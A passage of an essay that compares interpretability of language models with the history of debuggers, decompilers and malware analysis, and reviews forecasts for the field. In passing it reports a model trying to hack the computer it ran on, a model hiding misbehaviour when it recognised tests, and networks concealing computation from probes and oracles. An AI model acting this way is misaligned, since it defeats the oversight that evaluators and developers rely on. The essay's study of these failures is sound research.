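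Attribution graphs come closer to explaining behaviour, since they connect named parts and predict what a change will do. But each graph covers a single prompt. Someone who knows how the model gets from Dallas to Austin doesn't yet know whether it uses the same steps for Munich and Bavaria, let alone when it would deliberately give a false answer. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers once hoped to foresee problems in untested situations, as a programmer who has reverse engineered a binary can. No tool for full-scale models has been shown to do this reliably, although the unbalanced brackets that misled Gao's sparse model show what success would look like.

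### What people outside the laboratories use

Outsiders can already run many of these tools. Neuronpedia offers features, a circuit tracer, steering (changing a feature to alter what a model writes) and an interface that other programs can use. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code for their lens and a demonstration that runs in a browser. MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026) describes an interface that lets ordinary users look inside a chatbot's network before the chatbot writes anything.

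Linear probes are probably the closest to maturity, because anyone with labelled examples can measure how often a probe is right. Neurons may become an alternative for people without labels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

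The same study has an application that did not depend on a planted flaw. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, for instance about cyberattacks. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. A developer could respond by choosing a different method. Autoencoder features and attribution graphs, by contrast, seem to be used mainly by other interpretability researchers, which makes them closer to the decompilers of the 1990s than to Ghidra.

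### The seven questions for language models

The designers of a language model defined what its arithmetic operations mean, but not what its features and neurons mean. The J-lens partly gets around this by tying activations to words, which already had meanings before the model was trained. Malware analysts used Profibus numbers in a similar way. The J-lens works only for things the model could express in a single word.

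No specification covers everything a chatbot should do. An auditor can check answers to narrow questions against known facts, such as that Austin is the capital of Texas. Developers' rules for good behaviour are much less exact, so an auditor who finds the word "trick" in the J-space still has to judge whether the model is doing anything wrong.

Anyone who has a model's weights can easily repeat a run. Programs that pick the next word at random can pick the most likely one instead, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the poem. People who can use a model only through a company's website can't record its activations.

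Ground truth is the weakest point. Planted flaws, random networks and interventions each provide a little, but none can confirm that the network uses a feature in the way its label suggests.

No one designed the parts of a language model to be readable. If Cammarata is right, training makes neurons fairly readable anyway, and improvements meant to help networks learn have made them more readable. This readability would be a side effect, so developers could lose it by changing the architecture for some other reason.

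Developers of large language models give researchers more help than most developers of binaries do, but the help is uneven. Anthropic studies its own commercial models and publishes the results, while outside researchers work on open models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings about neurons apply to models whose architecture is secret.

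AI companies pay for much of the research, and some demand now comes from outside their laboratories. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But such buyers, like the customers who bought profilers, would have trouble telling an accurate tool from one whose answers only look right.

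## Which conditions the tools needed and which of them networks meet

Companies sold profilers for years before anyone could check them properly, so a tool can spread without meeting all seven conditions. The table shows how far each condition held in the nine cases.

| Case | Defined operations | Specification | Repeatable runs | Ground truth | Parts made for readers | Makers' help | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
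| Debuggers | Yes | Users supply it | Small programs at first, large ones later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Profilers | Yes, except timing | Hardly needed | Counts yes, times no | Only recently | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Decompilers | Yes | Not needed | Hardly needed | Yes | Yes, partly lost | From compiler makers | Yes |
| Malware analysis | Yes | Only for things it touches | Usually | For instructions, rarely for purpose | Yes, often hidden | No | Yes |
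| 6502 chip | Yes, but unused | Yes, but unused | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unused | No | Research only |
| Evolved circuit | Partly | Yes | On one chip, near one temperature | No | No | Yes | Research only |
| Modular addition | Arithmetic only | Yes | Yes | For answers only | No | Yes | Research only |
| Transformers compiled from programs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Research only |
| Large language models | Arithmetic only | For narrow questions | With effort | Very little | No | Uneven | Growing |

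In the table, language models have more in common with the evolved circuit than with any of the software tools. Both consist of documented parts in an arrangement nobody designed, but the circuit had far fewer parts and performed only one simple task.

### Defined arithmetic, undefined features

All of the software tools depended on the processor's manual, which toolmakers had from the start. A network's arithmetic is just as well defined. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ingredients of training as the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule for updating the weights. Researchers can inspect all of these and record every weight and activation during training. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity.

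Software, however, has a second layer of designed meaning. The manual defines `add`, but a programmer decided that one register would hold `x` and that the result would be a sum. Philosophers call the thing that carries a meaning the vehicle and the meaning the content. In `sumstore`, the register is the vehicle, the sum is the content, and the symbol information connects them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, so a "cat feature" can be a direction in the activations or a property of the picture.

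Nobody wrote down which direction in a network represents which property, and it isn't obvious what evidence would settle the question. A direction that responds to cats might represent cats, or anything shaped like a cat. Researchers can look at the inputs that activate it or at its effects on the output, but the two methods can suggest different meanings, as they did for the neuron that helped a model write "John" in two unrelated facts. A reverse engineer can have the same doubt about a variable in a stripped binary, but the programmer did intend that variable to represent something.

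### What could serve as a specification

An interpretability tool, like a debugger, can show how something works without a specification, but anyone who uses it to look for misbehaviour needs one. Every language model has one exact statement of purpose, its training objective. But a low error at predicting text, or a high score from an automatic grader, isn't quite what users want. Developers' written rules come closer but are much vaguer. People don't need a rule when a fault is obvious. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which people detected from the model's behaviour and fixed by changing its later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's circuits or activations played no part in detecting or fixing the fault.

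Deception is harder to define. Williams and colleagues ask whether current models have the mental states that lying requires, and how anyone would identify those states. Training a probe for deception requires labelled examples, and whoever labels them has to decide whether a mistaken answer, a role-played villain or a flattering half-truth counts as deception.

Narrower properties can have exact specifications. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define repeatability as producing bit-for-bit identical scores for picking each token whenever the model, set-up, prompt and random state are the same. They note that a system could meet this definition and still compute the wrong scores.

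### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Asking a chatbot the same question twice will probably produce two different answers. The best-known reason is sampling. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, but the answers can still vary.

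The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store a network's numbers to a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 1004 rounds to 1000 and 1008 to 1010:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4   =   1000 + 4   =   1000
1000 + (4 + 4)   =   1000 + 8   =   1010
```

This would be harmless if the order never changed. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changes to the parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), which may finish in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, quotes that explanation and disputes it. If a GPU multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times, it gets the same result every time.

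According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is variation in the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The fastest way to divide a long sum among the GPU's cores depends on the batch size, so the order of the additions changes with the server's load. The same set of requests always gives the same results, but each user controls only their own. In rr's terms, the other users' requests are unrecorded outside input.

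Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

A tiny rounding difference can have this effect when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" was more likely than "have" in one run, by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent, but "have" was more likely in another, by 46.65 to 46.64. Everything the model writes afterwards can then differ, so models that reason at length before answering are especially affected. Yuan and colleagues ran one such model on competition mathematics problems with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size,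 and its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared when they used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version.

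Within a year, vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, both had deterministic modes. Qin and colleagues tested four configurations of these modes, varying the batch and other conditions, such as how the server split up a long prompt. Three of the four always produced identical scores for a Llama model, but none did for a Gemma model. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it is slower than the ordinary modes. They also used automatic checkers to prove that Vosti meets their definition.

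The slowdown from deterministic operation has been shrinking. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) described deterministic operation as largely confined to debugging and verification. With the software of the time, a single request that required it could cut the output of a whole batch by 56 per cent. By November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had produced identical results at 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

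Engineers can therefore make networks repeatable, as they did with large programs. Interpretability researchers who run a model on their own machine can often get repeatable results by keeping the set-up and the batch the same, which they should do anyway when they compare runs with and without an ablation. Near-ties still limit what researchers can explain. A circuit might show why "Queens" and "New York City" were both likely outputs, but rounding can determine which one the model produces in a particular run.

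### Ground truth and readable parts

Developers of debuggers and decompilers had ground truth from the start, while developers of profilers got it only much later. Interpretability researchers have been quicker to build substitutes, such as compiled transformers, planted flaws and random networks. But these all test a tool on a specially prepared network, and the tool may do worse on an ordinary one.

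Williams and colleagues doubt that an ordinary network has one true set of features to find. A sparse autoencoder with room for more features often splits one feature into several narrower ones. Researchers tend to see this as a fault because they assume there is a correct number of features. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells or molecules without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention, which may depend on the purpose.

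Ayonrinde and Jaburi sound more confident in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. The two positions are compatible because several explanations can fit one network, as they did for XOR, while others do not. As with causal profiling, researchers can also measure what a particular change does without deciding how to divide the network up, but they learn only about the changes they try.

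The software tools also relied on parts that people had made for other people to read. Olah writes in the notes to his comparison that a program written as one giant function might be hard to understand, but he finds the idea of a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables "terrifying". By this standard, networks don't need anything like functions if their neurons or features are readable. Cammarata's evidence suggests that many neurons are readable, though nobody designed them to be. Gao and colleagues made readable parts more likely by training sparse models, which takes much more compute.

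Compiler writers could help because a compiler already has the names of a program's variables and only needs to save them. The developers of a language model can publish its weights, its training data and copies from earlier in training, but they have no list of what its neurons mean. Even with their full cooperation, researchers start with something like a stripped binary.

### The case that networks are easier

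Potts makes the most direct argument for optimism, in a draft essay for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. Potts argues that because neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", they should be much easier to understand than living things. Biologists are not discouraged by their task, and Potts thinks AI researchers should be as ambitious.

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists some practical advantages of studying artificial networks over studying brains. For instance, everyone who works on InceptionV1 can examine the same car detector, neuron 447 in layer 4c. Researchers can also start from random noise and adjust it step by step to create an input that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. If the result for a supposed dog-head neuron shows only an ear, the neuron probably detects ears. Cammarata and others rebuilt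 a large part of a network by hand and inserted it into the original.

Networks are easier to experiment on than software. Researchers can retrain a small network from different starting points or train a larger one to have a particular flaw, whereas an analyst can modify a binary but can't have its author rewrite it with one thing changed. Researchers can also run a network on millions of inputs, while Symantec's analysts had no enrichment plant on which to test Stuxnet.

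Potts's description needs some qualification. A model that searches the web is no more closed than a program that reads from a network, and people who use a model through a busy server don't get deterministic answers. More importantly, no one designed the mechanisms that training produced, and good access alone doesn't guarantee understanding, as Jonas and Kording found with the 6502.

Potts also concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer yet. He thinks someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour. He would still invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise.

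### The case that networks are a different kind of thing

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the problem is looking for mechanisms at all. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts together produce properties that no part has alone. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without tracing every neuron. People can't fully explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the one beside it.

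Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to use the smallest parts. A heart is a mechanism, and so is an ion channel in one of its cells. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* largely accepts that sufficiently complex AI systems are better studied as organisms than as technical artefacts, but still recommends studying their working parts and how those parts are organised, because biologists do the same. Programmers also choose a suitable level of explanation, and don't trace transistors to explain a crash in Firefox.

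Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be less than a kilobyte. They suggest that if such a short explanation were possible, the model itself could probably be far smaller. This is a good argument against expecting a one-paragraph summary of a model, but a weaker one against reverse engineering. Nobody can summarize the Linux kernel in a paragraph either, yet people understand it by knowing its general structure and looking up the part they need.

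Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. An AI system may be most dangerous in the unusual situations that a short explanation leaves out. The bracket circuit in Gao's sparse model is a small counterexample, because researchers could predict its failure on long lists from its detailed mechanism. A summary such as "the model closes nested lists with two brackets" would have missed that failure. Researchers would need explanations this detailed for behaviours that matter, and so far they have them only for simple tasks in small models.

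Hendrycks and Hiscott then review the field's record. In a 2020 study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network, hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used another set of texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion parameters performed one task, and its explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent". The J-lens and the new work on neurons, which came later, make that verdict look too harsh, but the field does show a pattern of early excitement followed by exceptions.

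Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from the top, with representation engineering. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that single parts must reveal little, because a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove entire layers. Redundancy would explain this equally well. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's network, removing even the most important neuron hardly affected the score.

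Participants in the forum discussion *SAE vs. RepE* saw no reason to choose between the approaches, just as programmers don't choose between profilers and disassemblers. One participant found a weakness in the Dallas experiments. To make the model answer with another place's capital, Lindsey and colleagues did more than switch off the "Texas" features. In one case they multiplied them by −2 and the features for China by 8. The participant argued that if the features had been cleanly separated, multiplying "Texas" by zero should have been enough.

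### Size, turnover and hidden computation

The seven questions leave out some differences, most obviously size. The programs in Quesma's backdoor tests were about 40 megabytes, and a terabyte of weights is 25,000 times that size. Size is also a bigger obstacle in a network than in a binary with the same number of bytes, because interpretability researchers have far fewer familiar patterns that would let them skip parts.

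Models are also replaced quickly. Quesma tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Ahmed was using Opus 5.5 before the end of the year. New programs also appear constantly, but the instruction sets they run on hardly change, so a tool such as gprof can last for decades. A sparse autoencoder fits only one layer of one model, so researchers have to train a new one and label its features for each new model. They can reuse their methods, and some results may also carry over, since Simon and colleagues list similar representations in different models among the regularities that a theory should explain.

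A more worrying difference is that training might teach a network to hide a computation without anyone intending it, whereas malware authors obfuscate on purpose. Suppose developers have a probe that detects toxic language in a model's activations, and they train the model to keep the probe's score low. The score could fall because the model becomes less toxic, or because it represents toxicity in a way that the probe misses.

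*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested this and found that the outcome depended on the training method. When the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, probes remained useful, and training sometimes made toxicity easier to detect. Probes had no such advantage when the model learned by imitating examples. With both methods, a new probe trained afterwards detected toxicity accurately again, so the model still contained that information. However, the measurements were noisy, and toxicity is an easy target because people can recognise it in text and label examples for the new probe.

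Packed malware has to unpack itself to run, and an analyst who catches it doing so can read the unpacked code using the processor's manual. A network similarly has to carry out any hidden computation in its activations, but a researcher who records the right activations may not recognise what they represent.

The tool itself can also hide information. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained models to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it, and then trained oracles on those models' activations. An oracle could become unable to detect the secret word that had been present throughout its training. The researchers could recognize this failure only because they had chosen the word.

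### Which differences matter most

These differences can be ranked by whether a widely used software tool has worked without the condition in question. Debuggers and decompilers need no written specification. Programmers debugged large programs for decades before rr let them repeat a run exactly, and malware analysts get no help from the people who wrote the malware. A network that lacks a specification, exact replay or help from its makers is therefore no worse off in those respects than much software.

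Every software tool relied on designed semantics, and this is the most important difference between software and networks. Even in obfuscated malware, each instruction has a published meaning, and so do the system functions the malware calls. In a network, only the arithmetic has a published meaning. Researchers can read every value, but they still have to discover what the activations represent before they can do most of what a reverse engineer does.

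The lack of ground truth matters almost as much, because wrong labels can go unnoticed without it. Profilers became popular without ground truth, and people relied on misleading profiles for years. Interpretability researchers can check their results better than most profiler users could, because they can intervene on the network, though interventions mainly test what a part does and are less able to test what it represents.

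Size and turnover make this work require more effort but don't change its nature. Hidden computation could matter more than either, since safety researchers most want to examine models that conceal something. It is unclear how likely hidden computation is, because an experiment on toxicity reveals little about a model with a reason to deceive.

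## What the history supports in forecasts

Most people who have published dates or odds for interpretability based them on something other than the history of debuggers and decompilers. That history is a tempting basis for predictions because those tools once barely worked and now work.

### Dates and odds

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the best-known forecast, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, in April 2025. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems in a leading model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. On the field's current path, Amodei "would bet strongly" on interpretability becoming "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI" within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). Anthropic also set a goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei feared that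 extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

Amodei calls this scan an "MRI for AI" and imagines developers diagnosing a problem, treating it and scanning again, as doctors do. Treatment may be harder than the comparison suggests. *The Story So Far*, a guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Anthropic's study of cases in which its model Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive, because it had been using them to recognise what it shouldn't do.

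Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once thought researchers might understand everything important in a model. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda describes going from expecting a small chance of enormous success to expecting "a high chance this is a medium big deal". Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and doubts that any other method could.

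The team announced its change of strategy in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that ambitious work had made disappointing progress and that most techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act as agents. The team would now measure itself on practical tasks. Its favourite example came from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model recognised that it was being tested. According to Nanda (2025) in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about a test and one about a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent, and the researchers did not need to know how the model recognised a test to get this result.

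The team doesn't rule out that ambitious approaches could work with more time. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in August 2026, is pursuing one. ARC wants to find explanations of trained models automatically and use them to predict behaviour that nobody could discover just by running the model many times. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the organisation "a ~10% chance of achieving our most ambitious goals" before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

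This depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of the table, for example, someone can eventually work out why, with a calculation that roughly agrees with the simulation. Christiano thinks this assumption very likely holds even for a model with trillions of parameters. The second, less certain assumption is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Training finds complicated behaviours by adjusting weights step by step, and ARC hopes that a similar search can find their explanations. Christiano puts the chance of that at "less than 50-50".

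If, for illustration, the bets had chances of 90 and 40 per cent, both would succeed 36 per cent of the time, so an overall figure of 10 per cent would allow for many cases in which success comes too late. Few forecasts in this field can be checked as early as Christiano's. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, or by August 2027.

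### Full understanding as a goal

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, argues for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares gaining this understanding to switching from print statements to a debugger. Each print statement displays only one value, and together they can add up to a misleading picture. With a debugger, the programmer notices several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects understanding to carry over to future models better than fixes that work for unknown reasons, which are like changing settings at random until a broken program runs.

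A commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because a model learns far more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Gao could instead aim for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, that person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong. Gao could also settle for answers that are better supported than the ones other methods give. The commenter saw little difference between that and the pragmatic approach, and noted that even this is hard in practice, partly because networks can compensate for parts that researchers remove.

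Another commenter defended ambitious goals for a different reason. When developers use a tool's readings to correct a model, they encourage misbehavior that the tool can't detect. If they understood why the model misbehaves, they might be able to remove the cause.

Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests. Gao thinks this shows that the field can measure progress and has a long way to go.

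The debugger comparison supports only part of this. Programmers use debuggers to check specific points in a program that they or their colleagues already mostly understand. Interpretability researchers can stop a network at any layer and read every activation, so in one sense they have had a debugger all along. But they lack a table of names like the one FLIT took from the assembler.

Decompilers are a better precedent for Nanda's approach, because analysts began buying them once Guilfanov stopped trying to produce code that would recompile. However, those analysts could check any doubtful line against the assembly, and users of interpretability tools have nothing as dependable.

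### Two questions on Manifold

On the website Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and a question's price is roughly the probability its traders give to "yes". Two of its questions don't measure interpretability well, although they look like forecasts for it.

The Manifold market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, about a language model from 2019, stood at 33 per cent in April 2026, with eight traders. Despite the title, the rules don't allow a percentage as the answer. The market resolves to "yes" once researchers broadly agree that they understand GPT-2. Otherwise, as one user pointed out, it stays open indefinitely, so it can never resolve to "no". The rules also define success in two ways, first as understanding the majority of the model's computations and then as understanding them fully. The 33 per cent could therefore mean that GPT-2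 is a third solved or that there is a one-in-three chance of ever solving it, or it could tell us very little.

The other question, on the prediction market Manifold, is whether by the end of 2026 we will have transparency into any useful internal pattern in a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. It has attracted 789 traders, and the market probability was 30 per cent in January 2025 and 26 per cent in May 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI, decides the answer by personal judgement and sold all his shares in the question to avoid a conflict of interest.

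This question is more about novelty than understanding. The answer could still be "no" if researchers explained a whole model and found only new combinations of methods known in 2006. When a trader on Manifold asked for an example of a behaviour whose explanation would count, Yudkowsky answered "being able to talk like a person", which gives researchers little idea of what to look for.

### What the forecasts compare networks with

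Among these forecasters, only Gao reasons from software tools, but without giving a date. Amodei compares interpretability to medicine and stresses that generative AI is opaque in a way ordinary software is not. Nanda compares it to biology, because evolution, like training, produces structures that work without being easy to understand. Christiano's examples come from mathematics and physics. Eric Ho of Goodfire, who admits to being "very biased", said in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that deeply understanding a language model is "very, very possible", because researchers have the perfect access that neuroscientists lack.

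Anyone who expects interpretability to follow the timetable of debuggers or decompilers would therefore have to work out that timetable from the history itself.

### How long the software tools took

The time a tool took to mature depends on the dates chosen for the start and the end of the wait, and both are open to argument:

| Tool | First version | Possible date of maturity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
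| Debugger | FLIT, 1959 | DDT on a commercial computer, 1961 | 2 |
| Debugger | Gill's EDSAC methods, 1951 | DDT, 1961 | 10 |
| Debugger | Gill's EDSAC methods, 1951 | Symbol information for compiled C, 1980s | 29–38 |
| Reversible debugger | Earliest examples, 1969 | rr on programs as large as Firefox, by 2017 | up to 48 |
| Decompiler | D-Neliac, 1960 | Lockheed's program conversions, 1967 | 7 |
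| Decompiler | Paper on dcc, 1995 | Hex-Rays, 2007 | 12 |
| Decompiler | D-Neliac, 1960 | Hex-Rays, 2007 | 47 |
| Decompiler | D-Neliac, 1960 | Ghidra available for free, 2019 | 59 |

The shortest delays are measured by a generous standard, since Kocher found interactive debugging rare eight years after DDT, and Lockheed's decompiler served only one company. Without those rows, the delays still range from 12 to 59 years.

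Interpretability's starting date is just as uncertain. Amodei dates the early work on image networks to 2014, while in 2023 sparse autoencoders raised hopes of interpreting language models. Adding the shortest delay to 2014 gives 2016, and adding the longest to 2023 gives 2082. Amodei's window of 2030 to 2035 falls 7 to 12 years after 2023, which happens to match two of the delays for decompilers. The 47 years before Hex-Rays would support a forecast of 2070 equally well.

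The number of years a tool took to mature is a poor measure of how difficult it was to develop. Interactive debugging spread slowly because computer time was expensive, and decompilers had few buyers until malware analysts wanted them. Interpretability already has hundreds of researchers and wealthy companies behind it, so the same amount of work could take far less time.

### Tools that never matured

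The table includes only tools that succeeded. It leaves out program slicing, for instance, and ranked lists of suspicious statements such as Tarantula's. A tool that has never matured has no delay to record, so the table makes maturation look faster and more certain than it was.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people invent ten kinds of tool, and four of them mature, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. The other six are still immature after 40 years. The four that matured took 25 years on average, and half of them matured within that time. Only two of all ten tools did, so the chance that a new tool matures within 25 years is 20 per cent instead of 50. Correcting the real figures in this way would require a list of every kind of program comprehension tool that people tried, including the forgotten ones.

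Selection can also make forecasts too pessimistic. In 2004, 44 years after the first machine-code decompiler, a forecaster might reasonably have counted such decompilers as failures, but Hex-Rays came out three years later. Caudle predicted in 1980 that only computer manufacturers would pay for a good decompiler, but security analysts later became the main customers. A long wait or a lack of buyers is therefore weak evidence that interpretability tools will never mature.

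### AI agents as interpretability researchers

All of these delays come from a time when people did the work. In *Humans vs. Machines*, the three best AI models finished two reverse engineering tasks 4.2 to 7.2 times as fast as the strongest human analysts. If agents could do the same for interpretability, decades of research might fit into a few years. But *Reveree* (2026) reports that even in ordinary software, agents working on hard binaries recover a program's structure and then get stuck trying to understand it, and that a larger budget or more reasoning rarely helps.

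Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested ten agents on interpretability itself. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese or tax filing, an agent had to pick the best of 131,072 sparse autoencoder features in a Gemma model. It wrote short texts and looked at which features responded. A good feature for Portuguese responds to Portuguese text but not to English text about Portuguese, and strengthening it makes the model write Portuguese. The researchers compared the agents' choices with features that experts had selected:

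| Score | Experts' features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the concept from other texts | 98.9 | 92.9 |
| Changing what the model writes | 57.8 | 31.5 |
| Overall | 85.6 | 65.8 |

The agents were nearly as good at finding features that respond to a concept, but much worse at finding ones that control it. They often misread their own measurements. More capable models generally scored higher, so the newest ones have probably narrowed the gap.

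Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents the harder job of explaining what each part of a circuit does. They used 84 networks from InterpBench, whose circuits follow known programs. The agent observed a component, guessed its role, tested the guess with an intervention and tried again if the guess failed. The best models put 79 per cent of components in the right one of five categories, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common category. They also identified 83 per cent of the tasks. The written descriptions of the components were weaker, and the highest average score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually began with sensible guesses but went wrong when testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run.

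Khan and colleagues could score these answers only because they had the programs. An agent explaining a well-known circuit in an ordinary network may simply remember the published explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) finds that agreement with human explanations can hide deeper problems. Better tools may not automatically help, since Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles give agents no clear advantage.

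Automated research has done better where a benchmark can show whether an idea worked. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported that agents had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 within 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The agents improved the model's training without having to explain how the model worked. Anthropic chose problems with objective benchmarks partly because people may miss an automated researcher's mistakes on tasks that are hard to supervise. Explaining an ordinary network is one such task.

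How much agents shorten a delay depends on how much of the work they can take over. If they do a share $s$ of it $k$ times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, then

$$\text{new delay} = \text{old delay} \times \left(1 - s + \frac{s}{k}\right)$$

If agents speed up 80% of the work fivefold ($s = 0.8$, $k = 5$), a delay of 47 years shrinks to 17. Even if agents did their share instantly, 9 years would remain, all of it work that people still do, such as checking explanations. Nobody knows the value of $s$ for interpretability, and it may approach 1 as models improve. Agents also speed up the development of new models, so there will be more to explain.

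Because of agents, the length of past delays is a poor guide to when tools for neural networks will mature. The reasons for those delays still matter, because an agent that produces a thousand explanations a day needs ground truth to check them against even more than a person who produces one a month.

### Milestones that could be scored

The Manifold questions lacked precise criteria, and one had no deadline. A useful milestone needs precise criteria, a deadline, and a judge who has no stake in the answer. These six milestones would test claims people have made about interpretability. The thresholds are suggestions, and forecasters would have to agree on them and set deadlines before testing began.

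| Milestone | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Detecting hidden flaws | An outside group prepares 100 models, half with a planted flaw. Auditors with access to the activations find at least 40 of the 50 flaws, raise at most 5 false alarms and clearly beat auditors without access. |
| A readable language model | Researchers replace every neuron's activations in a model as capable as GPT-1 with values simulated from written descriptions, and its loss rises by less than 5 per cent. |
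| Prediction without running the model | From the weights, researchers estimate how often a model solves a new type of mathematics problem, more accurately than somebody who runs it on examples with the same computing power. |
| A failure foreseen | Researchers use a circuit in a current commercial model to predict a new kind of mistake, publish the prediction, and then test it. |
| Agents as good as experts | An agent matches the experts' score of 57.8 for changing what the model writes, and explains circuits in newly trained networks that nobody has described. |
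| Routine outside use | An independent auditor uses one tool on two successive generations of a commercial model and publishes its error rate on known cases. |

Detecting hidden flaws would be a measurable version of Anthropic's goal for 2027. The company's 2025 audit covered only one model, and every team knew the model had a flaw. Gao hopes for an interpretable GPT-1, and the simulations of single neurons in Goodfire's paper are a step towards it. ARC is attempting something close to prediction without running the model, so some evidence could come by August 2027.

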